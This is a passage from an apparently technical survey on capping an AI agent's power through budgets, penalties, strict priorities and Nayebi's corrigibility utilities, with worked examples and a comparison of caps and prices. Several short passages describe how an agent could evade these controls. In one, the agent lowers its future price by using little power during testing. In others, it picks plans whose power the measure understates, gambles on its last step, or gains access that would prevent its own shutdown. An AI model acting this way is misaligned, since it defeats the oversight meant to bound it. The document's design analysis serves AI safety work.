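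Most agents lack such a model and represent their policies with neural networks. Paternain and colleagues show that using a network creates only a small gap if it can closely imitate every possible policy. If ε is the largest error in its action probabilities in any state, the gap is proportional to ε/(1 − γ), so it grows when the agent gives more weight to the distant future. They concede that many networks in use cannot closely imitate every policy, because they output only the mean of a distribution over actions and sometimes its variance. A network that outputs one bell curve could not represent a random choice between two very different actions.

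They tested the method in a small grid world where an agent had to reach a goal by one of two bridges. The shorter route used an unsafe bridge, and the constraint, which did not involve power, required the agent to avoid that bridge with 99% probability. When the researchers solved each penalized problem exactly, the gap almost disappeared. When they took a single learning step between updates to the penalty weight, it shrank more slowly. The agent learned to use the safe bridge in both cases, but with very coarse policies it learned no successful route.

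### A tie at the right price

By the theorem, the budget and the right penalty weight give the same optimal value, but the weight does not determine which policy the agent follows. At λ = 1/18, modest and sweeping both have a penalized score of 0.444, while middle has 0.378. An agent that maximizes this score may always pick modest, always pick sweeping, or mix them in any proportion. Always picking sweeping uses 10 units of power on average, which breaks the budget. Always picking modest uses 1 unit but gives a utility of only 0.5.

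A small change in λ breaks the tie but does not make the agent choose the lottery. The agent always picks sweeping at λ = 0.055 and always picks modest at λ = 0.056. A designer who has to fix λ should therefore round it up, since this loses 0.167 in utility but gives a policy that never takes over the network.

*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* shows why such ties are common. Once λ is fixed, the agent faces an ordinary Markov decision process, where some deterministic policy always maximizes the score. So if only a randomized policy solves the constrained problem, it must tie with a deterministic policy at the right value of λ.

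The post compares this with rock-paper-scissors. If Bob picks each option a third of the time, Alice wins as much on average with any strategy. But if she always plays rock, Bob can switch to paper, so she is safe only if she also plays each option a third of the time. The multiplier corresponds to Bob, and a policy solves the constrained problem only if changing the multiplier in response would not lower the policy's score. Always sweeping fails this test because it exceeds the power budget, which would raise the multiplier and lower the score.

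Replacing the penalty with a cleverer reward function does not always solve the problem. *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2021) studies goals that depend on how an agent divides its time among states and actions, a class that includes constrained Markov decision processes. It shows that a reward function that stays fixed over time cannot always express such goals.

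### The monitoring problem

*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the failure with an agent that has to monitor two regions. The paper, which has the same four authors as the zero-gap theorem, measures time spent in each region, but the mathematics is the same as for a power budget.

The world has three states, R₀, R₁ and R₂. From R₀, the agent must move to R₁ or R₂. From either of those, it can stay where it is or return to R₀. It has to spend at least a third of its time in R₁ and at least a third in R₂, and otherwise as much time as possible in R₀. It can do this by choosing each of its two available actions with probability 1/2 in every state, which over time splits its steps equally among the three states. It could not spend more time in R₀ without falling below the minimum for R₁ or R₂.

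If fixed rewards replace the two requirements, the agent earns 1 for each step in R₀, λ₁ for each step in R₁ and λ₂ for each step in R₂.

- If λ₁ and λ₂ are both below 1, the agent spends half its time in R₀, the most that the rules allow, and one of the regions gets less than a third.
- If λ₁ is above 1 and larger than λ₂, the agent stays in R₁ forever.
- If λ₂ is above 1 and larger than λ₁, it stays in R₂ forever.
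- If both equal 1, every step earns the same reward, so every policy is equally good.

The required policy has the highest score only in the last case, where it ties with every other policy. So no choice of λ₁ and λ₂ makes it the single best policy.

Adjusting the multipliers during learning does not make the policy converge either. In a run of 1,000 rounds of 10 steps each, the agent's rule for R₁ kept switching between always leaving and always staying. Neither rule solves the problem, although the average time in R₁ over all rounds was exactly a third. The researchers also tried a common variant that improves the policy a little at a time instead of fully solving each penalized problem. The policy still kept switching, and it responded late to changes in the multipliers. In one case λ₁ passed 1 near round 382,000, but the policy changed only near round 390,000, after the agent had fallen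 further behind its target.

This matters for a designer who trains an agent with an adjustable power penalty and then freezes the policy for use. If the website agent were frozen after run 3 in the table, it would choose sweeping every time. Paternain and colleagues wrote in 2019 that multiplier methods converge to the optimal solution, but their convergence theorem bounds the value of the dual function and does not show that the policy at any particular step is good.

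### Letting the price run during use

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues address this problem by continuing to adjust the multiplier after training. They treat it as part of the agent's observed state. During training, the agent sees many combinations of ordinary states and multipliers, and learns which actions maximize the penalized score for each. During use, the multiplier starts at zero. The agent acts for a fixed number of steps, the system updates the multiplier by the rule given above, and the agent then acts on the new value without further learning.

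As long as the multiplier stays above zero, it is proportional to the agent's total excess over its budget so far. After run 3 in the website example, the agent has used 21 units against a budget of 12, so the multiplier is 0.01 × 9 = 0.09. A large excess raises the multiplier until the agent changes its plan. Because the multiplier cannot go below zero, low use in quiet periods can offset only a limited amount of later use.

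The theorem assumes that some policy meets the constraints with room to spare, that the readings are bounded, and that each period gives an unbiased estimate of a policy's long-run averages. Under these conditions, the agent's average over time meets every constraint with probability one. Its expected average reward is at most ηD²/2 below the best possible, where D is the largest amount by which a single reading can differ from its limit.

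This guarantee is stronger than the budget in the original problem in one respect, because it covers the average over time within a single unending run. An agent that tosses a coin once and then repeats the same plan forever might use 10 units at every step. The guarantee does not limit the power used in any one period, such as a day or a week. In the website example D is 6, so a step size of 0.01 guarantees a utility within 0.18 of the best. A step size of 0.001 tightens this to 0.018, but an agent that starts at a price of zero would then choose sweeping ten times in a row before the price rose enough to stop it.

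The researchers tested the method on an agent that moved around a square area and had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four different regions. The agent met all four requirements in each of 100 independent runs of 200,000 steps. Averaging all the policies from training instead would give the same long-run behaviour, but storing every version of a neural network is impractical.

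An agent that learns from limited data can exceed its budget even if its policy converges. Bai and colleagues correct for this by training against a slightly tighter limit, so that the errors stay within the margin. In the website example, tightening the limit from 4 to 3.9 lowers utility by only about 0.006. However, the "zero constraint violation" in their title refers to the average, and with a limit of 3.9 the best policy still chooses sweeping in 32% of runs.

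### When the agent's model is uncertain

The zero-gap theorem assumes that the world has one fixed set of transition probabilities. A cautious designer might instead allow for a range of possible worlds and require the agent to stay within budget in the worst of them. The duality gap can then be greater than zero, as Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025) show in *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality*.

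Their example has two states. The agent starts in the first, where each step earns 1 point of task reward. The constraint requires a minimum score that the agent can earn only in the second state. In the first state, one action keeps the agent where it is. The other, a gamble, keeps it there with probability p and otherwise moves it to the second state, from which it always returns at the next step. The designer knows only that p lies between 0.25 and 0.75.

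The worst case for the task is p = 0.25, because the gamble then takes the agent away from its reward most often. The worst case for the constraint is p = 0.75, because the agent then rarely reaches the second state. The agent thus has to plan for both values of p at once. A power budget could have the same structure. Access to a new server might be useless, which is the worst case for the task, or it might let the agent into the whole network, which is the worst case for the budget.

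The paper reports a gap of 21/22 for a discount rate of 0.5 and a required score of 1, but no policy can reach that score, since the maximum in the worst case is about 0.22. The example does work with a required score of 0.1. The paper's formulas then give a best task return of 1.727 under the constraint and 1.755 with the best penalty weight, a gap of about 0.027. The theorem that a gap can exist therefore holds, but the gap in this example is much smaller than 21/22.

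The gap appears because averaging two policies no longer works as it did in the proof. *Efficient Policy Optimization in Robust Constrained MDPs with Iteration Complexity Guarantees* (2025) likewise explains that each policy has its own worst-case world, so averaging two achievable shares of time can give shares that no policy achieves. In the two-state example, an agent that decides at random on each visit to the first state should gamble about 42% of the time, which gives 1.727. An agent that instead tosses a weighted coin once per run, gambling always in 45% of runs and never in the others, meets the requirement and gets 1.755. In a world with known probabilities, the two ways of randomizing would be equally good. Ma and colleagues mention earlier work that closed the gap by allowing agents to randomize only once per run, which they regard as a change to the problem.

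A gap removes the guarantee that some price matches the budget in value, though Ma and colleagues acknowledge that it does not prove every multiplier method will fail. Their own method, which uses no price, estimates the worst-case total for each constraint. If the policy breaks a constraint by more than a small tolerance, the method improves only that total. Otherwise it works on the task and keeps the best acceptable policy found so far. In a test with a simulated running robot under an energy limit, it achieved more within the limit than a multiplier method did. Its guarantees on the task return and on the size of the violation it tolerates both weaken as the range of possible worlds widens. *Primal-Only Actor Critic Algorithm for Robust Constrained Average Cost MDPs* (2025) extends this multiplier-free approach to long-run averages.

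## Power budgets that hold on every run

With an average budget of 4, the website agent's best policy took administrator rights over the whole network in a third of its runs. A designer who cannot accept this needs a limit that applies to each run separately. McMahan and Zhu (2023), in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, study the strictest kind, which for power has the form

p₁ + p₂ + … + pₖ ≤ B, at every step k of every run that can occur

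where pₖ is the power used at step k. They compare it to a fuel tank, since a car cannot drive on the petrol that it has on average. They also show that a policy which is optimal under an average budget can break a per-run budget by any amount. Shrinking the average budget until every run complies can cost an arbitrarily large share of the return, and sometimes no policy is left at all.

### Keeping the remaining budget in the state

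To respect a per-run budget, an agent has to know how much it has already used. Suppose an agent has a budget of 4 units of power. It diagnoses a fault, which takes 1 or 3 units with equal probability, and can then repair it, which takes 3. An agent that knows only that the diagnosis is finished can't tell these cases apart, so it either never repairs the fault or exceeds the budget in half its runs. An agent that also knows how much power is left can make the repair when it has 3 units and stop when it has 1.

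McMahan and Zhu therefore add the total used so far to the agent's state. At each step, the method removes every action that has any chance of pushing the total above B. An ordinary learning or planning algorithm then maximizes reward over the actions that remain, with no multiplier to adjust.

Randomizing no longer helps under such a limit, because for every randomized policy that respects the budget, there is a deterministic one that also respects it and earns at least as much. With a per-run budget of 4, the website agent therefore goes back to the middle plan.

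The best return also jumps as the budget changes, from 0.6 at a budget of 9.9 to 1 at a budget of 10, whereas under an average budget it rises smoothly. Linear programming therefore fails here, though it can solve the average-budget problem. The per-run problem is NP-hard because it contains the knapsack problem, which is to choose the most valuable set of items that fits within a weight limit. With two budgets, such as one for power and one for money, even finding a policy that respects both is NP-hard. The problem is easier when power comes in coarse units. With whole units and a budget of 4, for example, the agent has only five totals to track.

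*Saute RL* (2022) adds the remaining budget to the state of agents that learn by trial and error. Each training run starts with a randomly chosen budget, so a single policy learns to handle different budgets and the designer can choose one when deploying it. *Saute RL* warns that requiring a limit to hold with probability one can be too restrictive, and its method does not prevent violations during training.

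Like an average budget, a per-run budget limits total power but not the level at any moment. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds a threshold for each action, which depends on the remaining budget, the number of steps left and the context. For instance, dividing the remaining budget equally among the remaining steps would allow 4 units per step at the start of a ten-step run with a budget of 40. After six idle steps it would allow 10, so a designer who never wants the agent to hold 10 units also needs a fixed cap on the level.

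### When no allowed action finishes the task

An agent that checks only its next action can reach a dead end. If taking a server offline uses 3 units and bringing it back uses 2, an agent with a budget of 4 can take the server offline but can't bring it back. Planning ahead avoids this if another route exists, and McMahan and Zhu's algorithm returns "Infeasible" when no policy can stay within the budget from the start. Dead ends cannot occur if every state offers an action that uses nothing. For a power budget, that action might be to stop and hand the task to a person, but the designer has to make sure that stopping is safe, and it isn't while the server is offline.

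In *Beyond Hard Constraints*, Brahmanage and Kumar (2026) estimate, for every state and action, the least that any policy would go on to use, and they allow the action only if the remaining budget covers that amount. They prove that a state which passes this test always has at least one allowed action. Their estimates are averages, however, because they aim to meet the budget only on average. They note that subtracting each cost from the remaining budget works only when the outcomes of actions are predictable.

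A power budget that holds on every run can keep an agent from finishing some runs of a task even when the budget exceeds the task's average need. Suppose that a task takes 1 unit of power in 80% of runs and 6 in the other 20%, and that the agent finds out which after it starts but before it uses any power. If it can stop without using power, a budget of 4 units per run lets it finish only the 80% of runs that need 1 unit. An average budget of 4 units would let it finish every run, because the average need is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 6 = 2 units.

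The agent responds differently to changes in each kind of budget. With a per-run budget below 1 unit, it finishes no tasks. It finishes 80% of them with a budget from 1 to just under 6 units, and all of them with 6 or more. Raising the limit from 1 to 5 therefore doesn't help the agent on this task, although it may allow dangerous plans elsewhere. With an average budget of 1.5 units per run, the easy runs use 0.8 units of the average and leave 0.7 for the hard ones, enough to finish about 92% of all tasks.

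Whether the unfinished fifth is a loss depends on what the 6 units are for. They may be access that a difficult repair requires, or administrator rights that nobody meant to give. An average budget allows both, while a per-run budget makes the agent stop in either case, and a person can then decide whether to grant the extra 2 units.

To guarantee that the agent always finishes, the designer would have to know the largest amount that any run might need. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) describes earlier research on learning the smallest safe budget from samples. That research assumes that every possible event has at least some minimum probability. Without an assumption like this, no number of successful trials could rule out a rare run that needs 60 units.

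### Limits between "always" and "on average"

Some limits allow a few runs to exceed the budget B but control how many, or by how much. Let D be the total power used in a run. A chance constraint requires the probability that D exceeds B to be at most α. A conditional value at risk constraint usually limits the average of D over the worst share of runs, such as the worst 20%. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (Jiang, Mai and colleagues, 2023) uses the term slightly differently, for a limit on the expected excess over B, where runs within the budget count as zero.

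For the task above, an agent that finishes every easy run and as many hard ones as the limit allows would achieve the following:

| Limit on power | Tasks finished |
|---|---|
| At most 4 units in every run | 80% |
| More than 4 units in at most 5% of runs | 85% |
| Expected excess over 4 units of at most 0.2 | 90% |
| Average over the worst 20% of runs of at most 4 | 92% |
| Average over all runs of at most 4 | 100% |

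The chance constraint doesn't depend on how far a run exceeds the budget. If the hard runs needed 600 units instead of 6, it would still allow them 5% of the time. The limit on expected excess would allow them only about once in 3,000 runs, and the limit on the worst 20% once in 1,000. These two limits are therefore better for a designer who worries about rare but extreme gains in power, provided that the measure of power is high in extreme cases.

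### Penalties that begin at the limit

Jiang and colleagues prove that a penalty can reproduce several of these limits once the state includes the total used so far. Their penalty costs nothing while the run stays within B. If the run exceeds B, the agent loses λ for every unit it has used in the whole run, so its score is

reward, if D ≤ B
reward − λD, if D > B

If λ is infinite, the best policy is also the best policy under a per-run budget. A finite λ can guarantee weaker limits. Let G be the gap between the best return without any limit and the best return under the per-run budget. Any λ of at least G/(αB) keeps the probability of exceeding the budget at or below α. A similar lower bound on λ guarantees that the agent stays within an average budget.

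If a finished task is worth 1, G is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 in the example. To keep violations to 5% of runs with a budget of 4, the bound requires λ to be at least 0.2/(0.05 × 4) = 1. This is conservative, because a hard run scores 1 − 6λ, so the agent gives up on hard runs once λ exceeds 1/6.

Two variants of the penalty give closer matches. If the penalty is the same fixed amount for every run over budget, the best policy at any λ is also best under some chance constraint. If the penalty applies only to a run's excess over B, the best policy is also best under some limit on expected excess. Neither theorem implies the reverse, that every limit has a matching λ. In the example, under either variant, the agent finishes all the hard runs or none of them, except at a single value of λ where it is indifferent. So the policy that finishes exactly 85% of tasks, which is best under a 5% chance constraint,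 is never the only best policy under either penalty.

A large finite penalty also differs from an enforced limit when violations are rare. Suppose a plan raises the task score by 0.01 but, in one run in a million, uses 6 units, which is over the budget. The expected penalty is 0.000006λ, so the agent accepts the plan at any λ below about 1,667. McMahan and Zhu's method would remove the plan. Jiang and colleagues' learning algorithm never removes actions and relies on the penalty to discourage them. The algorithm lowers λ by 5% whenever recent runs have all stayed within the budget, to keep the agent from becoming too cautious.

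### Strict priority needs a threshold

A designer might try to avoid choosing λ by ranking the objectives. Under this lexicographic ordering, the second objective matters only when plans tie on the first. If minimizing power comes first, the website agent idles, because idling uses no power and no amount of utility can make up for using any. If maximizing utility comes first, the agent picks sweeping.

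A threshold fixes this if the first objective is to minimize the excess over 4 units, max(P − 4, 0), and the second is to maximize utility. Idle, modest and middle all have an excess of zero, so they tie on the first objective and the agent picks middle, as it would under a cap of 4. The two rules differ only when every plan exceeds 4 units. If the agent had to choose between a plan with 7 units and one with 10, a cap would allow neither, while the ordering would select the plan with 7. That may be better than an undefined result, but if 7 units are already dangerous, it is worse than stopping.

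Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, show how an agent can learn a policy for objectives ranked by priority. The agent estimates each action's long-run value separately for every objective. In each state, it discards the actions whose value for the first objective is more than a tolerance τ below the best. It filters the remaining actions the same way for each later objective in order, then picks at random from those left. A second version, for policies with adjustable parameters, uses Lagrange multipliers to keep each higher-priority objective near its best level while improving the next.

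They prove that the first version converges to a lexicographically optimal policy in a finite world with bounded rewards. The proof also requires the agent to discount the future or be certain to reach an end, and to try every action in every state infinitely often. τ must be positive but smaller than the smallest difference between the true values of any two actions, a difference that a designer generally cannot know in advance.

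For any other τ, Skalse and colleagues prove that the eventual loss on the first objective is at most τ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount rate. The tolerance therefore acts as a kind of budget. If the first objective is to minimize power, a τ of 0.04 and a γ of 0.99 allow at most 4 units more than the least possible total. The designer doesn't need to know that least total beforehand, which they count as an advantage over ordinary constraints. But the totals are expected values, so a single run may use more, and the guarantee covers only the final policy, not behaviour during learning.

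### Preferences that justify strict priority

In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) ask what conditions someone's preferences must meet for a strict ranking to be the right way to represent them. Classical utility theory starts from four axioms about preferences between lotteries, which are sets of outcomes with given probabilities. Completeness requires that any two lotteries can be compared. Transitivity means that if lottery A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Independence means that mixing A and B with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, doesn't change which is better. Continuity means that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B. Together, the axioms imply that a single number can represent the value of each outcome.

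Melvin Hausner showed in 1954 that without continuity, the values become lists of numbers compared in lexicographic order. Shakerinava and colleagues add an axiom they call Safety First, under which a lottery with any chance of one terrible outcome, however small, is worse than every lottery without it. This conflicts with continuity, so they keep continuity only for comparisons among safe outcomes. They prove that such preferences always have exactly two levels. The agent first maximizes the probability of avoiding the terrible outcome, and then the expected utility of the safe ones.

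The extension to decisions over many steps also assumes that past events do not change how the agent ranks possible futures. A per-run power budget seems to violate this assumption. If the budget is 4 units, using 2 is harmless at the start of a run but exceeds the budget once 3 are gone. Including the remaining budget in the state solves the problem, because exceeding the budget becomes a single event that the agent can treat as the unsafe outcome. An optimal policy can then be deterministic and work from every starting state, which constrained Markov decision processes do not guarantee.

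The axiom is demanding when no action is perfectly safe. An agent that follows it would give up any amount of useful work to reduce the chance of a violation from 1.1 in a million to 1 in a million, and it would idle if that were the safest option. A chance constraint avoids this by accepting any risk below α. Shakerinava and colleagues acknowledge that strict ranking suits only objectives that nobody is willing to trade against each other, and that such cases may be less common in practice.

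### Nayebi's ranked utilities for corrigible agents

An agent is corrigible if it lets people correct it or shut it down. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, proposes to achieve this with five separate utilities, in order of priority:

1. Deference: the agent waits for a person's approval before it acts.
2. Switch access: its actions do not change whether the off-switch works.
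3. Truthfulness: everything it tells people is true.
4. Low impact: its actions leave a set of auxiliary utilities unchanged, as in attainable utility preservation, but according to what the agent believes about a world it only partly observes.
5. Usefulness: it does its task well.

The agent maximizes a weighted sum, α₁U₁ + α₂U₂ + … + α₅U₅, rather than literally comparing the utilities one by one. The weights are so far apart that a higher-priority utility outweighs the ones below it. This works because all five are bounded, just as Armstrong and Levinstein's penalty acts as a cap because the task score is bounded. If U₅ lies between −M and M, the task can never add more than 2Mα₅ to the sum. An impact of size x lowers the sum by xα₄, so the agent will refuse any impact larger than 2Mα₅/α₄, however much it would help with the task. With M = 1 and α₄ = 20α₅, that threshold is 0.1. Below it,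 the agent can still trade impact for usefulness.

The first theorem covers a one-round game in which the agent can disable the off-switch and act, wait for a person to approve or stop it, or shut itself down. With suitable weights, every optimal agent waits, leaves the switch working, tells the truth and has no impact, and only then maximizes usefulness. This holds whatever information the agent and the person have, and even if the person makes poor decisions. To show that the outcome is also good for people, Nayebi assumes that the person stops the agent whenever acting would be worse in expectation than switching it off, and that switching it off is worth at least zero. If the agent learns its utilities or plans imperfectly, the probability of a failure grows in proportion to those errors.

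The guarantee for many rounds is much weaker than it appears. It requires each safety margin to exceed 2Sγ/(1 − γ), where S is the sum of the first four weights plus Mα₅. The margin for low impact is less than α₄, while S is more than 4α₄ because the first three weights are each larger than α₄. The requirement can therefore be met only if γ is below 1/9, which means the agent must value the next round at less than a ninth of the present one. The bound on the probability of failure also contains a factor that grows more than ninefold with each extra round. At γ = 0.1 and ten rounds, this factor is about 1.1 billion, so the bound is informative only if the errors are minute. The theorem guarantees a net benefit to people only if usefulness is at its maximum in every round and the errors are exactly zero.

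One objection to strict ranking is that an agent uncertain about the future will almost never find two actions exactly equal on the first objective, so the other objectives will rarely affect its choice. Nayebi's construction partly avoids this because waiting earns the full deference score in each round no matter what follows, and the finite weights keep negligible differences in one utility from determining the choice. But an agent that plans ahead could still sacrifice some deference now for more later, which is why the theorem needs such a low γ.

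The list contains nothing that directly protects human life. A designer could add human survival to the auxiliary utilities under low impact, but it would then rank below deference and truthfulness. Low impact also has no threshold, since the theorems count any impact as a failure. Nearly every useful action changes something, and even the modest website repair uses 1 unit of power. A version that allowed impact up to a set budget would fit real tasks better, though Nayebi's proofs do not cover it.

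### How a dwindling budget changes attitudes to risk

A budget can change an agent's behavior before the agent reaches the limit. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop et al., 2025) studies agents whose resources rise with every gain and fall with every loss, and who must stop when nothing is left. Success refills this budget, so it does not cap power, but it creates incentives that designers of power budgets have to consider.

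An agent that runs out of resources loses all future rewards, which makes it cautious. But it cannot lose more than it has, so it ignores the part of a loss that exceeds its budget, which makes it reckless. With ample resources, neither effect matters and the agent picks the action with the highest expected reward. With few resources and a long time ahead, it picks the action most likely to keep it running. With few resources near the end, it gambles because it has little future reward to lose.

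The paper's example is an assistant whose budget is a user's accumulated satisfaction. The user ends the conversation when that runs out. The assistant can ask for more detail, which always adds 1 point. It can give a moderate answer, which adds 10 points with 90% probability and otherwise loses 20. Or it can give a very detailed answer, which adds 10 points with 95% probability and otherwise loses 100. When the assistant has 10 points and one round left, it counts any loss as only 10:

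| Answer | Expected value with full losses | Expected value to the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for detail | 1 | 1 |
| Moderate | 7 | 8 |
| Very detailed | 4.5 | 9 |

The assistant gives the very detailed answer, although the moderate one is better for a user who bears the whole loss. A larger penalty for the worst outcome would not help, because the assistant would count even a 1,000-point loss as 10. Jarne Ornia and colleagues conclude that the designer has to make a safer alternative more attractive instead. Here, raising the reward for the neutral outcome above 9 would lead the assistant to ask for detail. This works only because asking and the very detailed answer never produce the same outcome. Making the agent plan over a longer period can also help, since it then has more to lose by stopping.

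These results assume a single resource, known probabilities and a perfectly rational agent. The gambling incentive also applies to a power budget if the only consequence of exceeding it is that the run ends. An agent with 1 unit left could take 10 units in its final step, collect the reward for finishing and lose nothing by being stopped. McMahan and Zhu find this incentive in earlier learning methods, which end a run when the agent exceeds the budget but let it keep its reward. Removing the 10-unit action before the agent can choose it prevents this.

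## Caps and prices when the right limit is unknown

A designer usually has to set a limit before knowing how much power a task needs. The agent often finds this out later, for instance by opening the website's code and seeing whether an ordinary login is enough. Unlike a cap, which stays fixed, a price lets the agent adjust its use of power to what it has learned, and the outcome can be better or worse as a result.

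The standard theory of this choice comes from an economics paper, Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974). In it, a planner controls a producer that knows its own costs better than the planner does, either by ordering a fixed quantity or by announcing a price and letting the producer respond. Applying this theory to the power of an AI system is an analogy, with the designer as the planner and the agent as the producer. Even recent work on AI taxes and caps is mostly about companies. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) discusses taxes for harms such as higher electricity bills near data centres, and *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* (felipecalerof) compares caps and taxes on the computing power that companies use for research.

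### The simple case

Suppose that P units of power give a task benefit of

(a + θ)P − cP²/2

and cause an expected harm of dP²/2, measured in the same units. The number θ (theta) shows how useful power turns out to be for this task. It averages zero and has variance σ². The agent knows θ when it acts, but the designer doesn't. The next unit of power adds a + θ − cP to the benefit and dP to the harm, so c is how fast the benefit of further units falls and d is how fast their harm rises.

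If the designer knew θ, the ideal amount of power would be (a + θ)/(c + d), where the next unit does as much harm as good. Without knowing θ, the best cap is

B = a/(c + d)

Under a price λ, the agent takes power until the next unit's benefit equals λ, so it uses (a + θ − λ)/c. The best price is d times the best cap, and at that price the agent uses

P = B + θ/c

Average use is therefore the same under both rules, and only the response to θ differs. This response raises the expected benefit by σ²/c, because the agent uses more power when power is more useful. It also costs (c + d)σ²/(2c²), because swings above B do more damage than equal swings below B prevent. The price's advantage over the cap is

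σ²/c − (c + d)σ²/(2c²) = σ²(c − d)/(2c²)

This is Weitzman's formula in different letters. For example, let a = 10 and let θ be 1 or −1 with equal probability, so that σ² = 1:

| | c = 1, d = 4 | c = 4, d = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal power | 1.8 or 2.2 | 1.8 or 2.2 |
| Power under the best cap | 2 | 2 |
| Power under the best price | 1 or 3 | 1.75 or 2.25 |
| Average net benefit, ideal | 10.1 | 10.1 |
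| Average net benefit, cap | 10 | 10 |
| Average net benefit, price | 8.5 | 10.09 |

The price does worse than the cap by 1.5 in the first case and better by about 0.09 in the second. Under a price, the agent responds too strongly to θ because the price stays the same while the harm of each further unit rises. Its response is five times the ideal in the first case but only 1.25 times in the second. Under a cap, the agent can't respond at all. The price does better if the agent's response is less than twice the ideal, which happens when d is smaller than c. The cap does better if the harm of each further unit rises faster than its benefit falls.

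### How badly each rule can fail

Weitzman observed that prices can be a disastrous choice far more often than quantities can. With d = 1 and σ² = 1, a price outperforms a cap by at most 0.125, at c = 2. At c = 0.2, the price is worse by 10, because the benefit of power hardly flattens and a change of 1 in θ moves the agent's power by 5 units. The website agent is an extreme case, since its power jumped from 1 unit to 10 when the price fell below 1/18. A designer who is unsure of c therefore has a reason to prefer a cap.

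The formula assumes that marginal benefit and marginal harm change along straight lines. Watson and Ridker (1984), in *Losses from effluent taxes and quotas under uncertainty*, instead used curves estimated from data. For AI, a sudden jump in harm is the more serious possibility, for example when an agent gains enough access to prevent its own shutdown. felipecalerof argues that such jumps favour caps and that smoothly rising harm favours taxes.

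Suppose that using more than 2.2 units causes a catastrophe in the second case above. At the best price of 2, the agent uses 2.25 units half the time. A cap of 2.2 units would prevent the catastrophe whatever θ is, and a price of 2.2 would also prevent it, but only because θ never exceeds 1.

*Uncertainty and the Choice of Pollution Control Instruments* (Adar and Griffin, 1976) found that taxes and standards do equally well on average when only the damage is uncertain. Weitzman's formula likewise has no term for this uncertainty, as long as the harm is unrelated to θ. If power tends to be most harmful when it is most useful, the price's advantage over the cap falls by κ/c, where κ is the covariance between θ and the unexpected part of the harm per unit. In the second case, the cap is better if κ is above 0.375. For example, an agent that repairs a hospital's network may need wide access for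 the same reason that a mistake there would be dangerous. felipecalerof makes a similar exception for companies, noting that those willing to pay the most for computing power may also bring the highest risk.

### Several agents under one limit

Prices do better when many agents with unrelated tasks share the work and the harm depends on their combined power. Suppose that n agents replace one, each with a θ of variance σ², and that their combined benefit flattens at the same rate c as before. The price's advantage becomes

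σ²(c − d/n)/(2c²)

With c = 1 and d = 4, the price does worse than the cap by 1.5 when there is one agent, but better by 0.3 when there are ten. With ten agents, the individual swings in power use partly cancel out, and each agent still uses more power where it is more useful.

This works only if the values of θ are largely independent. If they all rise and fall together, the price is worse by 1.5 again, however many agents there are. With ten agents, any correlation above 1/6 makes the cap better. Copies of one model that work on similar tasks could easily exceed that correlation, especially if they share mistaken ideas about when power is useful.

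Weitzman mentions a third arrangement, fixing the total and letting producers trade shares of it. For AI agents, a scheduler could hold a fixed pool of permissions and give them to the agents that would gain most. The total would stay fixed even if every agent wanted more power at once.

### Caps that do not bind and agents that misjudge

The quantity in Weitzman's model is an order to produce an exact amount, but a power cap is only an upper limit. The two are equivalent only if the agent would always use at least as much power as the cap allows. If it would sometimes use less, Weitzman's formula understates the value of the cap.

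Take c = 4 and d = 1 again, but let θ be 4 or −4. An order to use exactly 2 units gives an average net benefit of 10, and the best price gives 11.5. An upper limit of 2 units gives 10.69, because the agent uses only 1.5 units when θ is −4. Raising the limit to 2.8, which is ideal when θ is 4 and changes nothing when θ is −4, increases the average to 11.49. The price's advantage is therefore only about 0.01 over this limit, compared with 1.5 over the exact order. The remaining loss under the limit occurs when θ is −4, because the agent uses 1.5 units and the ideal is 1.2.

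A price also depends on the agent's judgement of how useful power is. Suppose the agent acts on θ + ε, where ε is an unrelated error with variance τ². The price's advantage becomes

[σ²(c − d) − τ²(c + d)]/(2c²)

In the second case of the table, this is negative once τ² exceeds 0.6, so the price does worse than a cap when the variance of the agent's errors is more than 60% of the variance of θ. The errors have no effect under a cap that always binds.

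An agent might also misrepresent its needs. Weitzman notes that producers have an incentive to distort information while the planner is still making the plan, but cannot hide the facts later if the planner measures output accurately. Accurate measurement gives less protection when the price keeps changing. *On the Superiority of Corrective Taxes to Quantity Regulation* (Kaplow and Shavell, 2002) points out that a firm will anticipate how its choices affect future tax rates. Similarly, an agent that understood the multiplier updates described earlier could lower the price it faces in use by using little power during testing.

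### When the measure understates power

Both rules act on measured power, which may differ from true power. Suppose that measured power is half of true power for every plan, and that θ is zero. In the case with c = 1 and d = 4, an agent under a cap of 2 can use 4 units. Under a price of 8, the effective price is 4 per true unit, so the agent uses 6. The net benefit falls from 10 to 0 under the cap and to −30 under the price. In the case with c = 4 and d = 1, the cap no longer binds, and the agent uses the 2.5 units it would use without a limit. Under the price it uses 2.25. The net benefit is 9.4 under the cap and 9.8 under the price. In both cases, the error does more damage under the rule that is already worse according to Weitzman's formula.

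Errors that vary between plans are more dangerous, because an agent that compares many plans tends to pick one whose power the measure understates. *Environmental regulation, asymmetric information, and moral hazard* (Wainwright, 1999) describes the same problem among firms, which get around limits based on proxies by adjusting whatever is costly to measure.

In the website example, suppose the agent can find many variants of the sweeping plan. All have a utility of 1 and use 10 units of power, but the measure adds an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 2 units to each reading. The readings for the other plans are correct. Under a cap of 4, the agent picks a sweeping variant if any of them reads 4 or less. Under a price of 0.1, a reading below 6 is enough, because the variant then scores higher than the modest plan's 0.4. The chance that the agent takes over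 the network is:

| Variants of the sweeping plan | Cap of 4 | Price of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 2% |
| 100 | 13% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 74% | almost 100% |

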